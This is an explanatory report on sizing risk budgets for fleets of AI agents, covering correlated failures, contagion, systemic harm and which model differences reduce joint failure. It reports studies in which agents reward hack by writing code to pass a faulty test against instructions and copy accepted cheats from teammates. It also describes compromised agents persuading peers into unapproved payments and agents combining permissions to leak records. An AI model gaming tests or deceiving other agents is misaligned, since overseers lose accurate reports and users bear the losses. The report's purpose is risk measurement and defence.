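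An operator can therefore use the floor to work out how large a fleet the budget can support and how much prevention is worth. Removing the shock altogether would raise the number of agents from 24 to about 1,900 within the same $10 million. An operator who needs only 20 agents can stay within the budget without doing this, while one who wants a thousand has little choice but to remove most of the shared risk.

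Shrinking the fleet helps much less if the operator can't accept even one irreversible failure. A shock has a 0.8% chance of occurring each month, and each agent has a 50% chance of failing in one, so a single agent has a 0.4% monthly chance of a failure caused by a shock. With ten agents, the chance of at least one such failure is already practically 0.8%, so cutting a fleet from a thousand agents to ten would barely reduce it. The only real options for avoiding even one failure are prevention and making shocks rarer.

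Nagaraj and Lee themselves recommend something close to a budget. They want regulators to cap how far financial firms can depend on one shared system, such as a foundation model, and to impose a charge that rises with the concentration. Both measures would limit exposure to the shared cause but not eliminate it.

### The price of prevention

Developers already limit what agents can do. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports on 35 participants in a study of how developers handle agents' risks. Fifteen fixed some actions or outputs in advance, eight restricted the tools agents could use or how they could use them, seven required people to confirm or revise actions, and five gave the agents easier goals. Each of these measures removes some of what makes an agent useful.

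*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. Restricting a model can hurt its performance mainly on harder tasks. An experiment in *No More, No Less* (2026) limited how much of its internal capacity a small language model could use to check whether brackets were balanced. Under moderate limits, accuracy stayed nearly perfect on easy cases but dropped sharply on hard ones. Bracket matching is very different from purchasing, but a similar drop there would matter because operators often want agents for the harder work.

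Nagaraj and Lee include a cost for prevention in their single-agent model, at 4.0 per unit, compared with 1.0 for review and 1.2 for the ability to reverse mistakes. The lowest-cost acceptable design still prevents 99.1% of the irreversible transfers, and prevention makes up almost half of its total cost of 8.9. But Nagaraj and Lee invented these costs, and they assume that the last percent of prevention costs the same as the first. In practice, the last few transfers an operator blocks may be the ones customers most need.

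They also argue that prevention gets cheaper relative to monitoring as attackers improve. If monitoring must grow with attackers' abilities at a rate *g* a year, and the operator discounts future costs at a higher rate *r*, then monitoring that costs $1 a year at the start has a total present cost of

$$\frac{1}{r-g}.$$

At a discount rate of 10%, this is $10 if attackers never improve, $20 if they improve by 5% a year and $100 if they improve by 9%. Deleting a dangerous permission costs the same amount once, however capable attackers become. The comparison leaves out the value of the work the agent can no longer do, which is lost every year and could grow as agents become more capable. The advantage is also smaller for partial prevention, as the paper shows, because better attackers keep finding new routes that the operator must close.

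Choosing carefully which permissions to remove can reduce the loss. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) starts from test questions with right and wrong courses of action and lists the permissions each course of action would require. The operator then removes only the permissions that the wrong actions need and the right ones do not. In an example about marking classified documents, removing two permissions stops an AI system from over-classifying text and from leaking secrets to someone without clearance, but still allows the correct action.

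Removing the shared cause works when harmful and useful actions need different permissions. Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents need permission to place orders for both. Taking it away would make the fleet useless, and withholding the price alert would make the agents buy at worse prices. The operator has to limit the total instead, either by running fewer agents or by checking every order against a common balance.

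## Whether total harm is the sum of the agents' separate harms

Every budget described so far adds up the agents' separate losses. The guarantee for ES limits holds no matter how those losses depend on each other, but the operator has to measure each agent's loss while it runs with the rest of the fleet. Testing one agent at a time can miss losses, because agents may behave worse around other agents and one agent's failure may cause others to fail. Even a correct sum can understate the harm to society, for example when so many services fail at once that nobody is free to repair them.

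### Agents that copy each other

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to see how the presence of other agents changes an agent's behavior. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, a kind of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

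Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may have made whole teams more likely to cheat, but cheating also rose when Vaid planted a single accepted cheat in the record. It rose from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in a second and from 17% to 58% in a third.

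Rejecting cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system had accepted anything. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the system had accepted.

These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, because no honest agent could pass the tests. Most of the experiments also used a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the effect can be zero for some models. But an operator who had tested the main model on its own would have underestimated how much it cheated after an accepted cheat by a factor of about 13.

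Nagaraj and Lee describe such influence with one number, λ, between zero and one. Each agent's loss is what it would lose alone, *Z<sub>k</sub>*, plus a share λ of the other agents' average loss:

$$L_k=Z_k+\lambda\,\bar L_{-k}.$$

Now average this over all *K* agents. Each agent's loss appears in *K* − 1 of the *K* averages on the right, so those averages themselves average out to the fleet's average loss. This gives

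$$\bar L=\bar Z+\lambda\bar L,\qquad \bar L=\frac{\bar Z}{1-\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.5, the fleet's loss doubles in every outcome, so its ES doubles too. For the fleet that faced a shock in 0.8% of months, a $10 million budget would allow 11 agents instead of 24. A hundred agents that each meet a $100,000 ES limit when tested alone could have a fleet ES of $20 million.

A constant λ only magnifies risk that is already there. In a very large fleet of otherwise independent agents, it raises the average loss but leaves that average almost certain. The result changes if agents defer to each other more under stress. Suppose that they share no model and no shock, and that each would lose μ on average if alone. Let λ be λ<sub>0</sub> in calm months and a higher λ<sub>1</sub> in stressful ones, which occur with probability *p*. In a very large fleet, the average loss per agent is then *v*<sub>0</sub>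 = μ/(1 − λ<sub>0</sub>) in calm months and *v*<sub>1</sub> = μ/(1 − λ<sub>1</sub>) in stressful ones. If *p* is at most 1 − τ, ES per agent tends to

$$v_0+(v_1-v_0)\,\frac{p}{1-\tau}.$$

All the agents' losses rise in the same months, so pooling doesn't remove the difference. Running every agent on a different model doesn't remove it either, because the link between their losses comes from how the agents respond to each other.

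But this effect may be small for reliable agents. With μ = $2,000, no deference in calm months, λ<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and stress in 0.8% of months, the 99% ES is $4,400 per agent. That is more than twice the average loss but only about 1% of the $402,000 floor that a shared shock produced. λ<sub>1</sub> would have to reach about 0.996 to match that floor.

The linear formula may understate how strongly agents copy. It implies that three cheaters influence an agent three times as much as one, but in Vaid's experiment the first accepted cheat had most of the effect. Nobody has tested the claim that deference rises under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They suggest repeating existing herding experiments with tighter deadlines or conflicting evidence.

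ES limits still bound the total when agents copy each other, provided the operator sets the limits using losses measured in the fleet. Euler shares need the same data. Copying affects Mohammadi's shared account less, because the account charges every order, copied or not.

### When one failure causes others

A failure can also spread directly, as when one agent writes a false price into a file that others read. Nagaraj and Lee model the fleet as a random network in which each agent is linked to *c* others on average, for example through shared credentials or tools. A failure crosses each link with probability *q*. The product β = *cq* is roughly the average number of agents that one failed agent directly causes to fail.

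If β is below one, outbreaks die out. At β = 0.5, one failure causes half of another on average, which causes a quarter of another, and so on, for a total of two. If β is above one, an outbreak can reach a fixed share *S* of the fleet, however large the fleet is. An agent escapes only if no affected agent passes the failure to it. The number that do is random with mean β*S*, and in a large network the chance that it is zero is *e*<sup>−β*S*</sup>. The affected share therefore satisfies

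$$S=1-e^{-\beta S}.$$

For β = 2 the solution is 0.797, so about 80 of the hundred agents would fail, at a cost of $80 million. At β = 1.2, just above the threshold, the outbreak still reaches 31% of the fleet.

An operator would probably notice if ordinary failures spread at β = 2. With independent first failures at 0.8% per agent, a large outbreak would occur in nearly half of all months, and each agent's failure rate in the fleet would be close to 40%. Failures that spread easily but rarely start are more dangerous, because years of records might contain no example of them.

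Splitting the fleet into *m* isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place to a share *S*/*m* of the fleet. With four groups and β = 2, that is about 20% of the agents, or $20 million. This assumes that each agent has as many links within its group as it had across the whole fleet. If the operator instead cuts the links between groups without replacing them, each agent keeps about a quarter of its links, β falls to 0.5, and large outbreaks stop. An attacker who can start a failure in every group avoids the *S*/*m* limit.

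Agents can also persuade each other. A compromised agent might ask another to make a payment and say it was approved, without breaking into anything. If each agent can message *c*′ others and each accepts such a request with probability *p*, Nagaraj and Lee replace β with *cq* + *c*′*p*. A fleet looks safe if its technical term, *cq*, is 0.8, but a persuasion term, *c*′*p*, of 0.4 brings the total to 1.2. The sum assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure by both routes, so it overstates the danger if the agent can only pass on the request. Either way, separating the agents' credentials does little if they can all still message one another.

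Vaid observed agents copying a cheat in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat appeared to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap may overstate the neighbors' influence, because a tempting problem makes both an agent and its neighbors more likely to cheat. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

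ES limits still work under contagion on the same condition as before, because each agent's losses include those caused by other agents. Euler shares still add up to the total, but they can direct the operator to the wrong agent. Suppose one agent's error always causes four others to fail, and each of the five loses $1 million. If they never fail in any other way, their shares are equal, yet preventing the first error would save all $5 million. Tasche's argument for Euler shares assumes that enlarging or shrinking one agent leaves the other agents' losses unchanged, which is not true under contagion.

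### Harm that grows faster than the losses

Suppose that each failure in the hundred-agent example takes down a service, which costs society $1 million a day until a repair crew restores it. The crew can restore one service a day. If two services fail together, the first costs $1 million and the second $2 million, because it has to wait. The total for *N* simultaneous failures is

$$1+2+\dots+N=\frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

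million dollars, which grows roughly with the square of *N*. Ten failures in ten different months cost $10 million, but ten at once cost $55 million.

| Pattern | 99% ES of summed losses | Average monthly harm with the queue | 99% ES with the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $4.0 million | $1.1 million | $10.3 million |
| Common shock | $51.5 million | $15.7 million | $1.4 billion |
| Comonotone | $80 million | $40.4 million | $4.0 billion |

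The agents' separate ES figures still sum to $80 million, but the harm under a common shock is 17 times that. The queue makes even the average harm depend on how the agents fail together. Without it, the average was $0.8 million in all three patterns.

Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk*, provide a general way to measure such harm. For each possible outcome, an aggregation function Λ turns the list of separate losses into one figure for the harm to the whole system. An ordinary risk measure ρ<sub>0</sub>, such as ES, then applies to that figure:

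$$\rho(L_1,\dots,L_n)=\rho_0\big(\Lambda(L_1,\dots,L_n)\big).$$

They prove that every systemic risk measure that meets their axioms has this form. The crucial axiom is consistency. If a regulator considers one pattern of losses at least as bad as another in every outcome, it must also consider the first at least as risky overall.

The plain sum is one possible choice of Λ. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2015) point out in *A Unified Approach to Systemic Risk Measures via Acceptance Sets* that if the sum were a suitable measure of systemic harm, coherent limits on each institution would be enough. They object to the sum partly because it lets one bank's profits cancel another's losses, although a regulator can't normally move money between them. This matters less here because the agents' losses are never negative. But the sum also ignores how losses are spread, so ten $1 million failures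 count the same as one $10 million failure.

An aggregation function can also include contagion. In an example based on Chen and colleagues' model, two firms each owe half their debt to the other and half to outsiders. One loses $1 million and cuts its payments, which forces the other to cut its own payments, which hurts the first firm again. If *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> are the cuts in millions, then

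$$y_1=1+\tfrac12 y_2,\qquad y_2=\tfrac12 y_1,$$

and the cuts are $1.33 million and $0.67 million. The initial loss of $1 million has become $2 million of missed payments. As Biagini and colleagues note, an analyst can either start with losses that already include such effects or let Λ calculate them. Doing both would count the contagion twice.

The timing of help also matters. *Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) distinguishes the money needed to repair damage afterward, as in a bailout, from capital that firms hold beforehand. In the two-firm example, giving the first firm $1 million in time prevents all $2 million of missed payments. For the hundred agents, preventing one of 50 simultaneous outages saves $50 million, because 50 outages would cost $1.275 billion and 49 would cost $1.225 billion.

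When harm grows this way, separate ES limits no longer bound the total, even if the operator correctly measures each agent's loss within the fleet. ES is still a suitable measure of the final harm, but the operator has to apply it after Λ. As with the overloaded reviewers, the risk doesn't scale in proportion, so Euler shares no longer add up to the total, but Aumann-Shapley shares still do.

Chen and colleagues propose an allocation that generalizes both rules, but their main results also assume proportional scaling. They say a similar split into Λ and ρ<sub>0</sub> works for convex measures that don't scale proportionally, which would include the repair queue. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (2025) instead uses a game to divide systemic risk among banks, and presents the method as suitable for every systemic risk measure in the earlier literature.

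A shared account can adapt more easily because it records how many risky actions are pending. In the repair example, it could charge $1 million for the first action that might cause an outage, $2 million for the second, and so on. A $10 million budget would then allow four such actions at a time, and if all four failed, the harm would be $10 million. With a flat charge of $1 million per action, the same budget would allow ten, and the harm could reach $55 million.

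### Harm that neither agent could cause alone

Suppose one agent can read customers' medical records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can email anyone but can't open the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can if the first passes one to the second.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses three capabilities to prove that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. One agent has *u*<sub>1</sub>, another has *u*<sub>2</sub>, and a forbidden capability *f* requires both. Each agent passes a test for whether it can reach *f* alone, but the pair can reach it together. This can't happen if every capability depends on just one other, because any route to *f* would then start from a capability that one agent already had, and that agent could reach *f* alone. Spera acknowledges that the counterexample is deliberately simple and that security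 researchers have studied such combinations for decades.

Spera also gives a test for groups. The operator lists the smallest sets of capabilities that lead to something forbidden, then checks whether the agents' combined capabilities include any of those sets. Compiling the list can take an impractical amount of computation, but once the list exists, each check is quick. The test assumes that agents can freely combine their capabilities, so it may reject a fleet whose agents can't communicate. It also misses dangerous combinations that the operator's model of the system leaves out.

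*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise concludes that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together. It cites an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which combinations of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for models working alone.

Each agent's measured loss may be zero when tested alone, and no risk measure computed from those two zeros can reveal the risk of running the agents together. If the leak occurs in the fleet, the operator can assign the loss to either agent or split it between them, and the ES guarantee applies again. But the operator would need to have seen or simulated such leaks to know how likely they are. Removing one of the two permissions, or preventing the agents from exchanging records, works without that estimate.

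### Measuring a particular fleet

An operator can test whether agents behave worse together by running the same tasks with agents alone and in a group, then comparing failure rates. If the linear model is right, the ratio of the average loss in a group to the average loss alone estimates 1/(1 − λ). Because these agents rarely fail, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.8% to 1.6% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,900 simulated agent-months in each condition, and more if agents in the same run tend to fail together. The operator should repeat the comparison under stress, since a low λ in calm conditions does not rule out a high one in a crisis.

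Contagion is easier to test. The operator can plant a harmless error, such as a false supplier address, in one agent and count how many others repeat it directly from that agent. The average over many trials estimates β for this kind of error. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) also suggests recording how long an error takes to reach half the agents, which would show whether anyone has time to intervene.

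Ordinary records of the fleet's total loss can't replace these experiments. Nagaraj and Lee warn that copying, contagion and a hidden shared cause all make losses rise together, so the totals look much the same in each case. To tell them apart, the operator has to vary who can message whom, preferably at random, and see whether joint failures change.

The operator should test the repair queue in a separate drill, taking down one service, then five, then twenty, and recording the average loss per failure each time. If that average stays constant, adding up the losses is adequate over that range. If it rises, the measurements give a first estimate of the aggregation function.

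## How alike AI agents behave, and what makes them fail together

The hundred agents have a 99% ES of $4.0 million if they fail independently and $80 million if they always fail together. Separate ES limits allow for the larger figure, so an operator whose agents are independent leaves 95% of the budget unused. An operator who wrongly assumes independence could approve twenty times the intended risk.

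Agents can fail together for at least five reasons, which call for different remedies.

| What the agents share | Example among purchasing agents | What would weaken the link |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Every copy misreads the same discount | Running some agents on another model |
| Similar training | Models from different companies learned the same mistake from the same web pages | Choosing models that make different mistakes |
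| The same instructions, tools or data | All the agents read a price feed that carries a false price | Separate sources |
| The same trigger | A genuine price alert reaches all the agents at once | A limit on the total, or fewer agents per alert |
| The same automatic rule | Every agent reorders when stock falls below 20% | Different thresholds and delays |

Real agents often share several of these at once, while most studies vary only one or two.

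### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Unlike Chen's study of 67 models, this comparison separates identical mistakes from different ones.

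Two models from the same company agreed more often than other pairs, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two models of average accuracy, by 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on Hugging Face. Buying from a second company therefore removes only part of the similarity, and buying more accurate models may add to it.

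The same researchers also simulated a hiring market, which is closer to a fleet of agents making decisions. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. If they had all used one model, 75% would have received none. With twenty different models, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants probably suited no firm, so the models' errors don't explain the whole excess over 0.3%. But the result is far from both independent and comonotone decisions.

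Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. If *c* is how often two models agree and *c*<sub>0</sub> is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

In the simplest version of κ, two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

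Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. They also found that AI judges working without an answer key gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. An operator who uses one agent to check another may therefore miss mistakes that both agents make.

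### Hard questions or similar models

Models could also fail together just because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty and each AI model an ability. In that analysis, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

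This doesn't prove that the models are independent. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found hardly any excess correlation, although those models probably have much in common. The excess reappeared as they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample shares a weakness, the analysis attributes the resulting errors to the difficulty of the questions. The Hugging Face models also formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their skills, which suggests that some of the similarity is real. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so they doubted that difficulty explained the trend they observed.

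This dispute matters less for the size of a budget than it seems. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint failures can be described as independent failures once some hidden variable is known. In the common-shock fleet, that variable is the shock. If a false alert fools a hundred agents at once, the loss is the same whether the alert was hard to detect or the agents shared a flaw.

The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy, because replacing models helps when they share a flaw but not when the task is one that every model fails. How the operator assigns work also matters. If each agent handles different invoices, the difficult ones arrive separately and the failures they cause average out. Benchmarks give every model the same questions, so they overstate the dependence between failures in such a fleet.

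### Trading agents and false news

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between a share's price and its underlying value. Any sensible trader buys an underpriced share, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the price gap explained and correlated the rest across models.

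Among the 21 pairs of models, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated trades, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could reduce the variance of the remaining trades from 0.021 to no lower than 0.010, so diversification can't remove about half of it.

These findings are suggestive, but the sample is small. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the reported significance is probably overstated. What was left after removing the price gap also includes reasonable reactions to price movements and analysts' views, so capable models may agree partly because they interpret the same information well.

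Ross and colleagues divide each agent's remaining behavior into a part common to its model family, a part common to all agents in the same environment, and an individual part. If these parts are uncorrelated and have variances *a*, *e* and *s*, the correlation between two agents is

$$\frac{a+e}{a+e+s}\ \text{within a family},\qquad \frac{e}{a+e+s}\ \text{across families}.$$

Using more families removes *a* from pairs in different families but leaves *e* unchanged. In practice, *e* also includes whatever different companies' training has in common, so these correlations alone can't distinguish the effects of similar training from those of a shared trigger.

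A second experiment did isolate the trigger by changing what the agents read while keeping the model the same. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one type of AI trader at a time, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the share's underlying value. The researchers then showed every AI trader eight comments per round saying that the estimate of that value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders.

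Similarity therefore helped when the information was good and did damage when it was false. All three types of AI trader followed the false comments, so mixing the types would probably have offered little protection, although the test didn't include a mixture.

### Which differences between models help

An operator who wants varied models needs to know which differences reduce joint failure. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models using their answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts. They measured similarity with a file compressor. They compressed two answers separately, then joined them and compressed the result. If the smaller of the two separate files has *s* bytes, the larger has *l* and the joined file has *j*, the distance between the answers is

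$$d=\frac{j-s}{l}.$$

Suppose two answers each compress to 1,000 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 1,600 bytes, the distance is 0.6. If it compresses to 1,200 bytes because the answers share many patterns, the distance is 0.2. The researchers repeated the calculation with each answer's bytes shuffled to estimate and remove what length and character frequencies alone would predict.

Pairs that were further apart on the compression measure gave fewer identical wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The correlation averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once the compression measure was held fixed. With two stronger methods of measuring meaning, the correlation for the compression measure weakened to −0.13 and −0.11.

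Tieman and Markou then used the measure to choose groups of five models. By majority vote, the chosen groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The number of questions that all five models got wrong was only 0.39 per 100 lower in the chosen groups. Choosing models this way seems to help a little, at least on benchmark questions. The study didn't test agents that use tools.

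The experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues is the clearest evidence that sharing a single model makes agents fail together, because they replaced one agent's model themselves and the agents' failures became less closely linked.

### Different models with the same data

Agents that run on unrelated models can still depend on the same database. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers AI reviewers who vote on changes to a computer system. If three of five reviewers must approve a change, and three rely on the same outdated data source, that single fault can be enough to approve a harmful change, even if every reviewer runs on a different model.

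He and Yu count the smallest number of faults that could reach enough reviewers to win the vote. They prove that adding reviewers cannot raise this number if three approvals are still enough, because faults that reach the original three would still win. Three copies of one model with separate data sources may resist a bad source better than three different models that share a source, though a flaw in the model could still mislead all three copies. He and Yu rely on proofs and simulations, so they can tell which reviewers are exposed to a fault but not how often real agents would fail.

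An operator can make a similar count for a fleet by listing every shared component and the agents that depend on it. If 60 of the hundred agents use one price feed, and each has $1 million at stake, a fault in the feed could directly cost up to $60 million. Calculating this upper limit doesn't require an estimate of correlation, but the result may be too low if the operator misses a shared dependency, such as two feeds that buy their prices from the same supplier and should be counted as one.

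### When automatic rules do the damage

Kohli (2026) reaches a different conclusion about shared models in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*. Kohli simulated AI agents that manage clients' investments. Each agent forms views on 20 shares, adjusts its client's portfolio, applies an automatic risk check and trades immediately. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and 30% halve theirs after the client's portfolio falls by 15%. These sales push prices down, which can trigger more sales.

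Kohli took the underlying returns from 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. The providers' market shares came from chatbot usage in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. In the main runs, AI agents managed 5% of the market. Each agent's view combined one part common to all providers, one specific to its provider and one specific to its client. Kohli took the correlation between providers' views, 0.48, from Ross and colleagues.

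To express how alike the views are, Kohli calculates the effective number of independent decision-makers. For *N* agents with average correlation *r*,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}.$$

This equals *N* for independent agents and one for identical agents. Let *h* be the client-specific share of the variation in views, *c* the correlation between providers, and *H* the sum of the squared market shares. With many clients, *N*<sub>eff</sub> approaches

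$$\frac{1}{(1-h)\,[\,c+(1-c)H\,]}=\frac{1}{0.6\times(0.48+0.52\times0.66)}\approx 2.0.$$

Millions of clients therefore have views about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even if an unlimited number of providers shared the market equally, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5.

Yet this similarity did not cause the largest market-wide losses. Kohli measured tail liquidation, the five-day market-wide fall that the agents' own trading causes in the worst 1% of cases. The table shows how several changes affected it.

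| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | No measurable effect |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on the agents' total trading on busy days | −35% |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. According to Kohli, similar views crowd agents into the same shares but don't make them sell the whole market, because views mostly move money from one share to another. The risk rules are what make agents sell everything at once. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, and slower trading worked best for rules that respond to a client's losses.

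Qualifying Nagaraj and Lee, Kohli argues that prevention should therefore target synchronized rules, not just the choice of model. But the simulation's design partly produces this result. A provider influences only its agents' views, while the risk rules use the same volatility estimate whatever the provider, so adding providers could not have made the rules less alike. The simulated agents are also formulas, not language models. If language models decided when to sell, similar models could cause the same rush to sell as a shared rule.

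Providers did matter when an error affected only one of them. Kohli gave one provider's agents falsely pessimistic views for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when this was the dominant provider, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, whether one provider was dominant or all ten were equal.

Not all of the remedies work for other fleets. Slower trading helps in a market because the effect of each sale on prices fades. If fifty purchasing agents each place the same $50,000 order over five days instead of five minutes, they still spend $2.5 million. The delay helps only if someone uses the time to stop them. Giving the agents different reorder thresholds helps more, because some of them then never place the order.

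### Measuring correlation without sharing clients' trades

No single investment platform can see how closely its agents' trades match those on other platforms, and platforms can't freely share client records. Kohli's solution needs only a daily sum. Each platform rescales each client's net trades to have mean zero and variance one, then adds them up. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation combines the platforms' sums and reveals only the total, *S*. For *N* clients with average correlation *r*,

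$$E[S^2]=N+N(N-1)\,r,\qquad N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{E[S^2]}.$$

*S*² averages 100 for a hundred independent agents, which gives an effective number of 100, and 10,000 for a hundred identical agents, which gives an effective number of one. The protocol adds random noise to *S* to hide any individual client, and the supervisor subtracts the noise's known variance from the average of *S*². In simulations representing 100,000 clients, the strictest privacy setting caused a median error of 0.2%.

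But the correlation was a poor warning sign. Kohli simulated 240 economies with different settings and used the first half of each to predict tail liquidation in the second. In economies held out for testing, the correlation between agents' trades explained about 1% of the variation, and provider concentration explained none. An index that combined the size of swings in the agents' total trading with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%. The same protocol can supply that total, so a supervisor might do better to collect it than to estimate correlation. However, all 240 economies came from Kohli's own model, and real markets may behave differently.

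### Which pattern to assume

None of these studies supports treating agents as independent when they respond to the same input. In most of them, dependence was well below perfect, except among near-identical agents doing the same task. The common-shock pattern is therefore the most reasonable starting point for a fleet that shares a model, a data source or a trigger. The comonotone pattern suits copies of one program that apply the same rule to the same feed.

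*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) summarizes dependence by the fraction of an agent's failures that come from a shared cause. In the common-shock pattern, that fraction is three quarters. The next table varies the fraction to help judge how much sharing is too much. It keeps each agent's failure rate at 0.8% and assumes that every shock makes half the fleet fail.

| Failures from the shared cause | How often a shock occurs | Fleet's 99% ES |
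|---|---|---|
| None | Never | $4.0 million |
| 8% | Once in about 63 years | $10 million |
| 25% | Once in about 21 years | $22 million |
| 50% | Once in about 10 years | $41 million |
| 75% | Once in about 7 years | $51.5 million |

Even if only one failure in twelve has a shared cause, the fleet uses up a $10 million budget. An operator who wants to treat the hundred agents as independent therefore needs strong evidence that they share almost no causes of failure.

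### Records from deployed agents

Counting past failures would not settle the question, because even at the 8% level, a fleet has an 85% chance of going ten years without a shock.

Triggers such as price alerts, outages and model updates are much more common than disasters. An operator could record every trigger, along with which agents received it, what each one did and how soon. These records would show how much of the fleet acts together before anyone can intervene. Mohammadi's analysis of public agent records did this for planted instructions. Kohli notes that comparable data on the trades of AI investment agents don't yet exist at scale.

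To separate the five causes, the operator would have to vary them deliberately. The operator could assign models, data sources and rule settings to agents at random, then compare pairs that share only one of these. If pairs with the same threshold act together more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same model don't, the operator should change the thresholds first. Random assignment matters because teams that choose the same model often choose the same tools and do the same kind of work.

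Estimating how often harmful shocks occur would still require records from many operators that give the cause of each incident. A year of records from a hundred fleets could provide as much evidence as a hundred years from one fleet, but only if the fleets' shocks were independent. If all the fleets run on one model and it fails everywhere in the same week, those failures count as one shock.

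## Who could hold the budget, and how agents and firms would respond

Whoever holds a risk budget must be able to see every agent that uses it and refuse any of them. A firm can do both for its own agents. Nobody can yet do both for agents across many firms, even though market crashes and bank runs, which worry regulators most, involve many firms at once.

| Possible holder | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it misses |
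|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that runs the fleet | Its agents' actions and most of their losses | Any action that uses its tools | Other firms' agents, and its own undeclared ones |
| A model provider | Requests to its models from all its customers | Those requests | Losses, and agents on other models |
| An underwriter | The jobs it covers | Cover for a job | Uninsured jobs |
| A financial regulator | What supervised firms report | Practices that break its rules | Most single actions until afterwards |

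### Firms and model providers

Software for controlling a firm's own agents is improving. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft described controls that let a company stop an agent from changing data mid-task while still letting it read data. Microsoft is also extending its discovery tools to 60 types of agents that run locally. Firms need such tools because they can't count an agent's risk against the budget if they don't know the agent exists.

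Even a complete budget limits only one firm's exposure. Suppose twenty firms each run fifty purchasing agents, and each firm limits its total exposure to $250,000. If a price alert prompts all the agents to buy, the firms can take on $5 million of exposure together without any of them exceeding its budget. That may be acceptable if each firm bears its own losses, but it isn't if the orders drive up the price or empty a supplier's warehouse, because each firm's purchases then raise the others' costs.

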